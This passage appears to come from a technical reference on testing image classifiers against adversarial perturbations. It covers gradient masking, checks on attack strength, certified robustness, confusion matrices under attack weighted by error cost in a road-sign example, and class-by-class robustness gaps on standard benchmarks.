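- The classifier runs the input through a network many times to clean it. The gradient has to pass back through every round, and it can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

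Saturated scores have the same effect, because cross-entropy gradients round to zero when the classifier is very confident. Training can also cause masking by accident. Carlini and colleagues warn that a weak form of adversarial training can give a network misleading gradients around each image, so that FGSM fails even though perturbations that flip the label still exist.

Athalye and colleagues also describe remedies. When a step has no useful derivative, the attack runs the real classifier on the forward pass but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step on the backward pass, a method called *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). If the step returns nearly the same image, as JPEG compression does, the substitute can return its input unchanged. A tester could attack the 16-level rounding defence of Hummel and colleagues this way. When the classifier is random, the attack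 averages the gradient over many random draws before each step, which is called *expectation over transformation*.

### Four checks on the attack

**Accuracy must reach zero at very large budgets.** At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, as explained earlier, no classifier can do better than guessing. At 1.0, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so if accuracy is above zero, the attack is failing, unless the classifier gives every image the same label. For handwritten digits, ℓ2 perturbations also have a limit. Carlini and colleagues put the median distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label at less than 9, so the median minimum perturbation cannot exceed 9.

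One defence combined many binary classifiers using an error-correcting code. The paper introducing it reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 and cited the curve's steep fall as evidence that the gradients were not masked. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite, because accuracy should have been far lower at that budget. They found that the defence passed its scores through a chain of exponentials and logarithms, which made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed the unnecessary steps, used a margin loss and added targeted attacks and restarts. Their attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 5%.

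This check needs each attack's raw results as well as the pooled curve. If accuracy under one attack rises with the perturbation budget, something is wrong with that attack. The pooled curve hides the rise because pooling counts an input flipped at a smaller budget as flipped at every larger one.

**Iterative attacks must beat single-step attacks.** An iterative attack can do everything a single step can, so a worse result means it has a bug or has become stuck. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single input. If the loss doesn't move mostly in the attacker's favour, a smaller step size may help.

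The table shows the results of this check and the next one for four CIFAR-10 defences that Dong and colleagues tested at 8/255. BIM, the basic iterative method, is essentially PGD without the random start. NES and NATTACK don't use the classifier's gradients and instead query its scores up to 20,000 times.

| Defence | Unmodified images | FGSM | BIM | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
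| ADP (an ensemble trained to make diverse predictions) | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 2.4% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 31.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| RSE (random noise inside the network) | 86.1% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 79.7% | 48.6% |

PGD training and ADP have the same accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, but ADP loses most of that accuracy under BIM, an iterative attack. Both defenses pass the check because BIM lowers their accuracy more than FGSM does. The large gap between ADP's two results shows only that FGSM badly overstated its robustness.

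**White-box attacks must do at least as well as black-box attacks.** A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so a better black-box result means that the white-box attack missed flips. ADP fails this check. It keeps 12.2% accuracy under BIM, a white-box attack, and 2.4% under NATTACK, a black-box attack, so BIM missed flips on at least 9.8% of the test images. The JPEG defence also fails, with 3.2% under BIM and 0.0% under NATTACK, even though Dong and colleagues gave BIM an approximate gradient for defences whose true gradient was unusable. This hardly affects a verdict on JPEG at 8/255, since 3.2% accuracy would fail anyway, but missed flips could matter more at a smaller budget.

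A failure can also mean that the gradient-based attack was too weak. TRADES kept 56.8% accuracy under BIM and 55.8% under NATTACK. But RobustBench lists it at 53.08% under AutoAttack, which consists mostly of gradient-based attacks, so TRADES probably doesn't have masked gradients. The tester should strengthen the white-box attack and compare again, image by image. The black-box attack should flip very few images that the white-box attack can't.

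The result also depends on which black-box attack the tester chooses. NES left ADP with 12.1% accuracy, almost the same as BIM, so it would not have raised suspicion. Transfer attacks, which build perturbations on another model, were weaker still. Images that BIM had altered to fool TRADES left ADP with 71.4% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues report that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time.

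A randomized classifier such as RSE can pass this check for the wrong reason. RSE looks very robust under NES because the random changes in its scores disrupt the search. BIM did better against RSE because Dong and colleagues averaged the gradients over the randomness. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the random numbers and attacking again. If the attack still fails, it probably isn't working correctly.

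An attacker can also fool a randomized classifier by submitting the same image repeatedly. Tramèr and colleagues tested one that mislabelled unmodified handwritten digits 5% to 10% of the time, purely by chance. If each attempt is independent, submitting the same image 20 times gives a 64% to 88% chance of at least one wrong label.

**Adding steps must eventually stop producing new flips.** If an attack fails this convergence test, described in the section on running attacks, the curve is too high. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, whereas black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries. Dong and colleagues' tests used 20,000 queries and may therefore have missed some flips.

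A classifier with masked gradients can pass this check. Against the linear classifier with rounded scores, PGD finds no flips after either 10 or 10,000 steps. A stable result is reassuring only if the attack also passes the other checks.

Carlini and colleagues call their longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some completely ineffective defences probably pass every item, and some of the strongest defences don't.

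### A malware test in which FGSM beat PGD

The comparison between iterative and single-step attacks assumes that both follow the gradients of the classifier being tested. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a malware detector that had no useful gradients because it was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. They trained a small neural network to imitate the forest, attacked the network, and tried the altered inputs on the forest.

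FGSM had a higher success rate than PGD at all eight budgets. At ε = 0.15 in standardised units, the forest mislabelled 52.9% of the FGSM inputs and 43.7% of the PGD inputs. These rates include the 11.8% of inputs that it mislabelled before any attack. Counting only initially correct inputs, as elsewhere in this reference, gives success rates of about 47% for FGSM and 36% for PGD.

This result doesn't show that the forest has masked gradients or that PGD was broken. PGD may have flipped more labels on the neural network, whose decision boundary differs from the forest's. Alevcan and colleagues argue that PGD's extra steps fitted its perturbations to peculiarities of the neural network. But those perturbations were also 21% smaller than FGSM's on average in ℓ2, so FGSM may have transferred better partly because it changed the inputs more.

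We can't tell from their figures which explanation is right. They define a transfer score as the success rate on the forest divided by the success rate on the network. Dividing the published forest success rates by the published transfer scores gives a success rate on the network of about 66% for both attacks at every budget from 0.01 to 0.20. This conflicts with their statement that success on the network rises with the budget, and it provides no evidence that PGD beat FGSM on the network.

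Single-step attacks have been recommended for testing deployed detectors at scale. FGSM, a single-step attack, may be a useful quick screen, but the forest's 47.1% accuracy under transferred FGSM is only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy at that perturbation size. A tester who can query the forest should attack it directly with a gradient-free method, and should compare FGSM with PGD on the neural network before drawing conclusions from how well the two attacks transfer to the forest.

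### How often defences fail against adaptive attacks

An *adaptive attack* is one the tester designs for a particular classifier after working out why standard attacks might fail on it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, that were presented as robust to white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof of robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the claims about their robustness held up.

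Testing practices then improved. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from nearly zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and almost all by 2020. They chose 13 defences from leading conferences, including ADP, and substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of every one. Almost all of the original papers had included some kind of adaptive attack, but often one that had worked against an earlier defence and did not suit the new one. (They selected the defences to illustrate different ideas, so 13 out of 13 isn't an estimate of the failure rate for all defences.)

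One of the 13 defences masked its gradients on purpose. At each layer, the network kept only the k largest values and set the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image could change which values survived, so the scores jumped unpredictably. In the original tests, which used 20 to 40 attack steps, the adversarially trained version had 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate wildly, and flips seemed to occur by chance. They then estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations to average out the jumps. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0.16%. PGD adversarial training alone keeps about 44% under AutoAttack, so adding this defence made the network much less robust.

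Another defence gave its top class a score near 0 and every other class a score near −200. Dividing the scores by a constant does not change the predicted labels, but it reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%, a clear sign that the attack's loss function suited the network badly. The defence assigned each image to the nearest of several fixed points, so Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack to move the image towards each wrong point in turn. This reduced accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 to below 0.5%.

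None of the 13 attacks needed a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with plain gradient descent on the whole classifier, including any preprocessing, and adding complexity only if this fails. The loss also has to track misclassification, because some of the original tests used losses that an attack could fully optimise without changing the predicted label. They conclude that nobody can fully automate the design of such attacks. A good result under AutoAttack is therefore weaker evidence for an unusual new defence than for ordinary adversarial training, which other researchers have already attacked many times.

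Hardware can also make the curve overstate robustness. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding errors and occasionally the label. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, report that ignoring this variation can overstate robustness by up to 4.6%. Their experiments covered graph neural networks, which classify items connected by links. The effect is limited to inputs very close to the decision boundary, but minimum-norm attacks produce such inputs, so it is worth classifying each one several times.

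### Proving a lower bound with randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* can prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes an input's label, but only for a modified version of the classifier. This version adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value in many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label.

Suppose the most common label has a probability of at least p_A under this noise, and every other label has a probability of at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then keeps its label for every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

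R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Setting p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, simplifies this to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

For example, if σ = 0.25 and at least 99% of noisy copies would get the label "stop", then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and R is about 0.58. No perturbation smaller than 0.58 can change the smoothed label. A 32×32 colour image has 3072 values, so each value can change by up to 0.58/√3072, or about 2.7/255, without changing the label.

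The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of the labels, in which a flat boundary separates "stop" from everything else. If 99% of the noise falls on the "stop" side, the image is 2.33 standard deviations from that boundary. Another label can become as likely as "stop" only once the image has moved that far, so that half the noise falls on each side.

The tester has to estimate p_A from samples, which limits the radius. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to only 0.95. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the image harder to classify.

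The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the developer has to deploy that version and run the network many times for each input. In return, the tester gets a radius for every input and can draw a certified curve, which shows the share of inputs with a correct label and a radius greater than ε.

### Complete verification

*Complete verification* works on the original network. Given enough time, the verifier will either prove that an input's margin stays positive throughout the ball or find a perturbation that makes it negative.

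Most verifiers start by quickly calculating how far each value in the network can move. Suppose an input x can range from −0.8 to 0.8, and a tiny network computes a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x) and a margin of 1 − a − b. Both a and b can reach 0.8, so the quick calculation gives a lowest margin of 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6. This result is inconclusive because a and b can't both be large at once, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, b is 0, and if x is negative, a is 0. The margin is at least 0.2 in both cases, so the label can't flip.

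Each split a verifier makes can double the number of cases it must check, so 30 splits could produce about a billion. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that verification was often impractical even for networks of modest size. Testers usually set a time limit and report the inputs that remain undecided. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, a classifier mislabels 430 either before or after an attack, the verifier proves 380 safe, and 190 remain undecided. Robust accuracy on these images is then between 38% and 57%.

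Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this can reduce its ordinary accuracy. One such network in Dong and colleagues' benchmark scored 66.3% on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, compared with 87.3% for one trained with PGD adversarial training and 92.6% for an ordinary network. Carlini and colleagues also point out that a proof covers only the inputs tested. It does not guarantee that the classifier will be equally robust on the next road sign or scan, so a certified curve still has sampling error.

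### Class-by-class certificates

Certificates can also show which classes lack protection. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, start from an existing measure called the GREAT Score, which needs no attacks. It gives each image a claimed lower bound on its ℓ2 minimum perturbation,

√(π/2) × max(p_y − max pᵢ, 0),

where p_y is the classifier's confidence in the true class and max pᵢ is its highest confidence in any other class. With confidences of 0.7 and 0.2, the bound is 1.25 × 0.5, or about 0.63. The GREAT Score averages these bounds over images from a generative model, and GF-Score averages them separately for each class.

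Among 17 CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ2 robustness, cats had the lowest average in 13 and dogs in the other four. Cars had the highest in ten. The model with the best RobustBench accuracy averaged 0.465 overall, but 0.283 for cats and 0.616 for cars. But some of the rankings are too close to trust. With 1,000 images per class, Shah and colleagues calculate a 95% margin of error of 0.069 for all ten classes together. In one model, dogs ranked below cats by only 0.015 (0.046 against 0.061).

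Two of five ImageNet models had a class with an average of 0.000. The formula gives zero only when the label is already wrong, so these models must have mislabelled almost every image in that class before any attack, or labelled it correctly by a tiny margin.

Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models treat classes less equally, because the absolute gap between the best and worst classes grows with the average score. But their Gini coefficients, which measure inequality relative to the average, suggest the opposite. On this scale, where zero means perfect equality, the two models with the best RobustBench accuracy scored 0.135 and 0.138, while two of the weaker ones scored 0.327 and 0.309.

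The average certified radius is often far below the average minimum perturbation estimated from attacks. One model in the study keeps 74.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If AutoAttack found every possible flip within that budget, the model's average minimum perturbation is at least 0.745 × 0.5, or 0.37. Its average certified radius is 0.111, less than a third of that.

The word "certified" also needs caution. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the score assumes the generative model closely matches the real data, and that it depends on the classifier's confidence. Dividing all the network's output scores by 2.7 moves no decision boundary, but it lowers the best model's average certificate from 0.465 to 0.330. In the version used for ImageNet, dividing by a small enough number would give every correctly classified image a bound near 1.25, even if it lay almost on the boundary,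 so the formula can't be a valid per-image bound at every scale. Shah and colleagues choose the scale at which the score's ranking of models best matches their ranking by ordinary accuracy, which does not prove that the bound holds.

GF-Score is therefore more useful for finding classes that need closer testing than for proving that a class is safe. For a proof, the tester can group the results of randomised smoothing or complete verification by true class and report the certified accuracy for each class.

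## Building a confusion matrix at each budget

A budget curve shows how many inputs flip, but not which labels they receive. A car that reads a stop sign as a yield sign will probably still slow down, but one that reads it as a speed limit sign may drive straight through the junction. To tell these errors apart, the tester builds a *confusion matrix under attack*, which counts how many inputs of each true class receive each predicted label under one attack at one budget.

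### Constructing the matrix

1. Choose one attack, including its loss, steps and restarts, and one budget ε in a stated norm.
2. Attack every test input that the classifier labels correctly when unmodified. Record the new label if the attack finds a flip and the true label if it doesn't.
3. Keep the original wrong label for every input that the classifier already mislabels.
4. Count n_ij, the number of inputs of true class i that end up with label j. In this layout each row is a true class and each column a predicted label, so the correct labels lie on the diagonal.
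5. Divide each row by its total, n_i, to get rates: p_ij = n_ij / n_i.

Converting counts to rates matters when the classes differ in size. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 speed-limit signs and 100 stop signs, and the attack makes the classifier label 40 speed-limit signs as stop signs and 30 stop signs as speed-limit signs. The first error has the higher count, but its rate is 4%, compared with 30% for the second.

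Papers don't all lay out the confusion matrix the same way. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the true classes in the columns and sets the diagonal to zero. Each column then adds up to the error rate of one class, and the largest column sum is one minus the worst-class robust accuracy. A reader who took the columns for predicted classes would swap "stop read as speed limit" with "speed limit read as stop".

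The inputs should come from held-out data. Jin and colleagues point out that the class with the lowest robust accuracy can differ between the training and test images, so a matrix built from training data may show the wrong class as the least robust.

### A worked example with three road signs

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester attacks a classifier at two budgets, using 100 images each of stop, yield and speed-limit signs. Each cell gives the number of images the classifier labels stop / yield / speed limit.

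| True class | ε = 0 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 98 / 1 / 1 | 80 / 15 / 5 | 45 / 25 / 30 |
| Yield | 1 / 97 / 2 | 10 / 84 / 6 | 22 / 66 / 12 |
| Speed limit | 0 / 2 / 98 | 3 / 5 / 92 | 4 / 11 / 85 |
| Accuracy | 97.7% | 85.3% | 65.3% |

With 100 images per class, each count is also a percentage of its class. Accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by 300, for example (45 + 66 + 85)/300 at a budget of 4/255.

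Some of these errors were there before the attack. Subtracting the matrix at ε = 0 leaves the changes that the attack caused:

| True class | Change at 2/255 | Change at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | −18 / +14 / +4 | −53 / +24 / +29 |
| Yield | +9 / −13 / +4 | +21 / −31 / +10 |
| Speed limit | +3 / +3 / −6 | +4 / +9 / −13 |

Every row sums to zero because each image that leaves one column enters another. At 4/255, the diagonal shows 53 flips for stop signs, 31 for yield signs and 13 for speed limits. Dividing each count by the number of images originally correct in that class gives the attack success rate, which is 54% (53/98) for stop signs and 13% (13/98) for speed limits.

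The subtraction isolates flips only if the tester followed step 3. If the attack also ran on the stop sign that the classifier had misread as a speed limit before any perturbation, and changed that prediction to a yield sign, the difference table would have one flip too few in the speed-limit column and one too many in the yield column.

An image's wrong label can also change between budgets, for example from "yield" at 2/255 to "speed limit" in a fresh run at 4/255. If the tester instead keeps the label from the smallest successful perturbation the attack found for each image, no off-diagonal cell can shrink as the budget grows, and the difference between two neighbouring matrices counts only new flips. The invented numbers follow this rule.

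Comparing successive matrices shows what kinds of errors each increase in budget adds, which can't be seen from the accuracies alone. Up to 2/255, the attack turned 14 stop signs into yield signs and four into speed limit signs. Between 2/255 and 4/255, it turned another 10 into yield signs and another 25 into speed limit signs. A tester who stopped at 2/255 would have concluded that stop signs mostly turn into yield signs, which is the less dangerous error.

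### Weighting the errors by cost

To combine the errors into one number, the tester gives each wrong label a cost, C_ij, and calculates the mean cost per image:

mean cost = (1/N) × Σ n_ij C_ij.

Suppose we assign a penalty of 10 to reading a stop sign as a speed limit, 2 to reading it as a yield sign, and 1 to every other error. At 4/255, the stop signs contribute 25 × 2 + 30 × 10 = 350, the yield signs 34 and the speed limits 15. The total penalty is 399, or 1.33 per image.

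| | ε = 0 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 7 | 44 | 104 |
| Total cost | 17 | 104 | 399 |
| Mean cost per image | 0.06 | 0.35 | 1.33 |

Up to 2/255, errors and cost both grow about sixfold. By 4/255, errors have grown about 15-fold and cost about 23-fold, because so many of the added errors are stop signs classified as speed limits. That cell of the matrix accounts for 29% of the errors at 4/255 and 75% of the cost.

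The calculation uses the full matrix, including errors the classifier made before the attack, because a misread stop sign is equally dangerous whether or not anyone tampered with it.

The costs are the weak point of this method. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) notes that cost-sensitive predictions need a cost matrix, and fills it with plausible but arbitrary values. Zhang and Evans do much the same for photographs, making it ten times as costly to turn a vehicle into an animal as into another vehicle. For handwritten digits, they imagine someone forging cheques and set the cost to the square of the difference between the digits, so changing a 1 into a 9 costs 64 and changing it into a 2 costs 1.

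A tester who can't justify one particular weight for an error can try several. If reading a stop sign as a speed limit had a weight of 5 instead of 10, the weighted total would grow 21-fold between ε = 0 and 4/255. With a weight of 100, it would grow 29-fold. In both cases the weighted total grows faster than the number of errors. But the tester should set the weights before the attack, as with the verdict budget.

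The mean cost also assumes that the three signs are equally common. If 10% of the signs on a real route are stop signs, 20% are yield signs and 70% are speed limits, the tester can weight the mean cost of each class by these shares:

0.1 × 3.50 + 0.2 × 0.34 + 0.7 × 0.15 ≈ 0.52.

That is well below 1.33, but it is the right number only if attackers target each type of sign in proportion to how common it is. An attacker who wants to cause a crash would choose a stop sign, where the mean cost is 3.50.

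Some classifiers use a cost matrix to choose the label with the lowest expected cost instead of the one with the highest score. The tester should then attack the whole system, including this step, and record the final label. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* assumes that a white-box attacker knows the costs. It also warns that, as the cost of missing one class grows without limit, such a classifier ends up always predicting that class.

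### Measures to read off the matrix

**Per-class robust accuracy** is the diagonal entry of the row-normalised matrix. At a budget of 4/255, it is 45% for stop signs, 66% for yield signs and 85% for speed limits, so the worst-class robust accuracy is 45%. Like any accuracy measured under attack, each figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

The largest off-diagonal entry in each row shows the **wrong label that class receives most often**. For stop signs, it is "yield" at a budget of 2/255 and "speed limit" at 4/255. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) call the wrong label given to an attacked input its *confound class* in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*.

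**The class false-positive score** (CFPS) measures how many of the classifier's errors end up in one class. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, define it as

CFPS(j) = inputs of other classes labelled j / all mislabelled inputs.

At 4/255, 30 stop signs and 12 yield signs become speed limits, so the score for "speed limit" is 42/104, or 40%. The scores always add up to 100%:

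| Label received | ε = 0 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 14% | 30% | 25% |
| Yield | 43% | 45% | 35% |
| Speed limit | 43% | 25% | 40% |

CFPS shows which classes receive other classes' misclassified images, which the diagonal can't show. At 4/255, misread signs are most often labeled as speed-limit signs. A tester looking only at the diagonal would see no problem with that class, because it has the highest robust accuracy of the three. Medi and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a set of small photographs, where deer had the lowest accuracy under attack but "cat" was the most common wrong label.

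CFPS is a share of the errors, so it can fall while errors become more common. The score for "stop" drops from 30% to 25% between the two attacked budgets, although the number of signs misread as stop signs doubles from 13 to 26. The formula also uses raw counts, so large classes influence the scores more than small ones. Row-normalised rates are better if the classes differ in size.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) separate the same two problems in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*. They use "source-class fairness" for how easily each class is misclassified and "target-class fairness" for how evenly the errors spread over the labels. They measure the first by the diagonal, or by the average number of attack steps needed to cause an error, and the second by the column sums. A tester who uses column sums should leave out the diagonal. Otherwise, a robust class can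 look like a common wrong label because its column includes its own correctly classified images.

"Class-wise accuracy" needs a similar check, because papers don't always use it to mean the diagonal. Medi and colleagues' formula also counts every input from another class that the classifier doesn't assign to the class being scored. For stop signs at 4/255, this adds the 174 yield and speed limit signs not labelled as stop signs to the 45 correctly classified stop signs. The result is 219/300, or 73%, although the classifier misreads more than half of the stop signs. With ten equally common classes, a class could score 90% even if every one of its images were misclassified.

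### Why the dangerous cell needs a targeted attack

Under an untargeted attack, the matrix records only the wrong label the attack happens to find for each image. Suppose a change of 2.5/255 can make the classifier label a stop sign as a yield sign, and a change of 3/255 can make it label the same image as a speed limit sign. At a budget of 4/255, both errors are possible, but the image appears in only one cell.

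In the example, the untargeted attack turned 30 stop signs into speed limits at 4/255, so at least 30% of stop signs can receive that label. It also turned 25 into yield signs, and a targeted attack might have turned some of those into speed limits. If the untargeted attack found every image that can flip, the true rate could be from 30% to 55%. If it missed some, the rate could be higher.

To measure this cell, the tester runs a targeted attack on every stop sign, with "speed limit" as the target. One suitable loss is

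z_t − max zᵢ, with the maximum over all classes except the target t.

The attack increases this difference and succeeds when the difference becomes positive. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* that a targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one because it has to raise one chosen label above all the others, while an untargeted attack only has to reduce the classifier's confidence in the original label. A targeted attack may therefore need more steps and restarts, so the tester should repeat the convergence checks for it.

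Repeating this for every pair of classes gives a *matrix of targeted success rates*, in which each cell is the share of images from one class that the attack can get classified as a particular label. One image can count in several cells, so the rows need not add up to 100%, and the attack has to continue on images that have already flipped to another label.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that targeted attacks at 4/255 can make the classifier read 48 of the 100 stop signs as speed limits and 41 as yield signs, and that together they affect the same 55 signs as before. Then 34 signs can receive either label. An attacker who always picks the label with the higher cost gets 48 speed limits and seven yield signs, at a mean cost of 4.94 per stop sign. The untargeted matrix gave 3.50, which understates the mean cost this attacker can cause by more than a quarter.

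Zhang and Evans instead add up the costs of every wrong label they cannot rule out for an image. Their rule gives (48 × 10 + 41 × 2)/100, or 5.62, for these attack results. This is more than an attacker could cause at one moment, since a sign receives only one label at a time, but it distinguishes an image that can be given one dangerous label from an image that can be given several.

A full targeted matrix takes a lot of computation. With 43 types of road sign, each image needs 42 targeted attacks per budget. The tester can avoid most of this work by running targeted attacks only for the pairs of classes that would be most harmful to confuse. With only two classes, the untargeted matrix is enough because each image has only one possible wrong class.

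### Targeted matrices in published work

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) contains an early matrix of this kind. The paper took 10,000 handwritten digits from the test set and attacked each one towards all nine other digits. The attack could change up to 14.5% of the pixels, and 97% of the 90,000 attempts succeeded. The matrix was not symmetric. For example, 1s were easy to turn into other digits, but other digits were very hard to turn into 1s.

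The paper also repeated the attack with nine limits on the share of changed pixels, from 0.3% to 38.3%. For each pair of digits, it combined the results into a "hardness" score, the area under the average distortion plotted against the success rate. This is close to a separate budget curve for every pair. But the score adds up area only over the success rates that the attack reached, so a pair where the attack gets stuck at 60% can appear easier to attack than one where it eventually reaches 100%. Plotting the success rate against the budget for each dangerous pair avoids this problem.

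*FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses confusion matrices to argue that robustness depends on the attacker's target. It studies small "student" networks that learn to imitate a larger robust network without access to its training data. Images of aeroplanes (class 0 in CIFAR-10's numbering) were especially likely to be mislabelled as trucks (class 9), but they withstood attacks aimed at other classes better.

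A targeted matrix adds this kind of information, but the evidence here is weaker than the description suggests. The columns of Li and colleagues' matrices are predicted labels, and they don't describe a separate targeted attack for each pair of classes. The matrices may therefore show only which labels the attacks happened to produce. If so, a low number of flips from class 0 to another class would not prove that an attacker couldn't cause more.

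To remedy this, they trained students on attacks spread over all the wrong labels. The benefit was small, as replacing these with ordinary attacks lowered the student's worst-class accuracy under PGD from 38.6% to 37.4%. They also found that pushing the attack too strongly towards an even spread weakened it, which makes such an attack unsuitable for measuring robust accuracy.

For each cell, a targeted attack gives a lower bound on the share of inputs that can receive the dangerous label, and a certificate can give an upper bound. Zhang and Evans calculated such upper bounds for a digit classifier trained to be verifiable, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. They could not rule out a change from 1 to 9 for 0.26% of the 1s, or from 9 to 4 for 10% of the 9s. For an ordinary network, the upper bound was 100% in every cell, which gives no information about its real robustness.

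Xin and colleagues adapt the radius formula for randomised smoothing to a single wrong label by replacing p_B with the probability of that label under the noise. Suppose σ = 0.25 and the classifier labels noisy copies of a stop sign "stop" 90% of the time, "yield" 9% and "speed limit" 1%. The radius is 0.33 for "yield" and 0.45 for "speed limit", so an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.4 might turn the sign into a yield sign but can't turn it into a speed limit sign. The ordinary certificate covers all wrong labels at once, so its radius is 0.33.

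### Common mistakes

**Counting clean errors as attack errors.** At a budget of 2/255, the classifier classifies six yield signs as speed limit signs, but it had misclassified two of them before the attack. A tester who blames all six on the attack might recommend adversarial training for a problem that better training images could partly solve.

Adding the matrices for 2/255 and 4/255 gives 125 "stop", 40 "yield" and 35 "speed limit" predictions for stop signs. In this sum, "yield" looks like the most common wrong label, even though "speed limit" is more common at 4/255. The sum also counts every image twice and doesn't describe the classifier at any budget.

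**Reading cells with few inputs.** The 23-fold rise in cost depends on one stop sign that the classifier read as a speed limit at ε = 0. If it had misread two, the rise would have been 15-fold. Sampling error is worse in single cells than in the whole curve, and it grows quickly with the number of classes. With 100 classes, the matrix has 9,900 off-diagonal cells, so a test set of 10,000 images has about one image for each. On such datasets, Li and colleagues report the worst 10% of classes instead of the single worst class, partly because each class has so few test images. A tester can also merge classes whose errors have the same consequences, such as neighbouring speed limits, as long as the attack isn't set to treat a flip within the merged group as a success.

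The loss used in an untargeted attack affects which wrong label the classifier gives, so two attacks can produce the same accuracy but quite different off-diagonal cells. Cross-entropy and margin losses tend to favour labels that the classifier already considers likely. If "yield" starts with a higher score than "speed limit", either attack may mostly produce "yield" and leave the dangerous "speed limit" cell almost empty. The tester should state the loss next to each matrix, and should not treat a low count in a dangerous cell as evidence of safety until a targeted attack on that pair of labels has also failed.

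## Which classes flip most easily, and why

On the standard image benchmarks, attacks flip some classes far more often than others, and the same classes tend to do worst in every network. In CIFAR-10, cats are almost always the weakest class and cars usually the strongest. The same problem affects classes where errors matter more, such as people. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 families, and Ahn's *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models* lists people among the seven hardest. Average accuracy under attack was below 13% in those seven families and above 19% in the rest.

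### Class gaps on six datasets

In 2021, Tian and colleagues measured the gap between the best and worst class on six image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and STL-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles, much like CIFAR-10's). For each dataset, they trained one network normally and another on attacked images. They tested the second network with PGD at its training budget, which was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.007 for ImageNet and 0.031 (about 8/255) for the rest.

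| Dataset | Gap for the ordinary network on unmodified images | Gap for the adversarially trained network under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 points | 6.0 points |
| SVHN | 5.5 | 37.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 | 52.8 |
| STL-10 | 36.1 | 51.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet | 68.0 | 78.0 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes accuracy less equal across classes. The table alone can't show this, because its two columns differ in both training and test. An ordinary network attacked at 8/255 would have almost no accuracy gap between classes, since it would misclassify nearly every image in every class.

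Results on unmodified images allow a fairer comparison and support the conclusion. The standard deviation of accuracy across CIFAR-100 classes was 12.7 points for Ahn's ordinary network and 21.6 for the PGD-trained version. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class was about 9 points below average in an ordinary network and about 30 points below in an adversarially trained one.

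Tian and colleagues also give the accuracy of every CIFAR-10 class for a larger PGD-trained network:

| Class | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 81.2% | 71.6% | 9.6 points |
| Trucks | 78.5% | 66.8% | 11.7 |
| Aeroplanes | 73.7% | 63.8% | 9.9 |
| Ships | 78.5% | 63.1% | 15.4 |
| Horses | 72.5% | 59.5% | 13.0 |
| Frogs | 73.9% | 57.4% | 16.5 |
| Birds | 51.9% | 39.1% | 12.8 |
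| Dogs | 49.4% | 38.6% | 10.8 |
| Deer | 54.2% | 36.7% | 17.5 |
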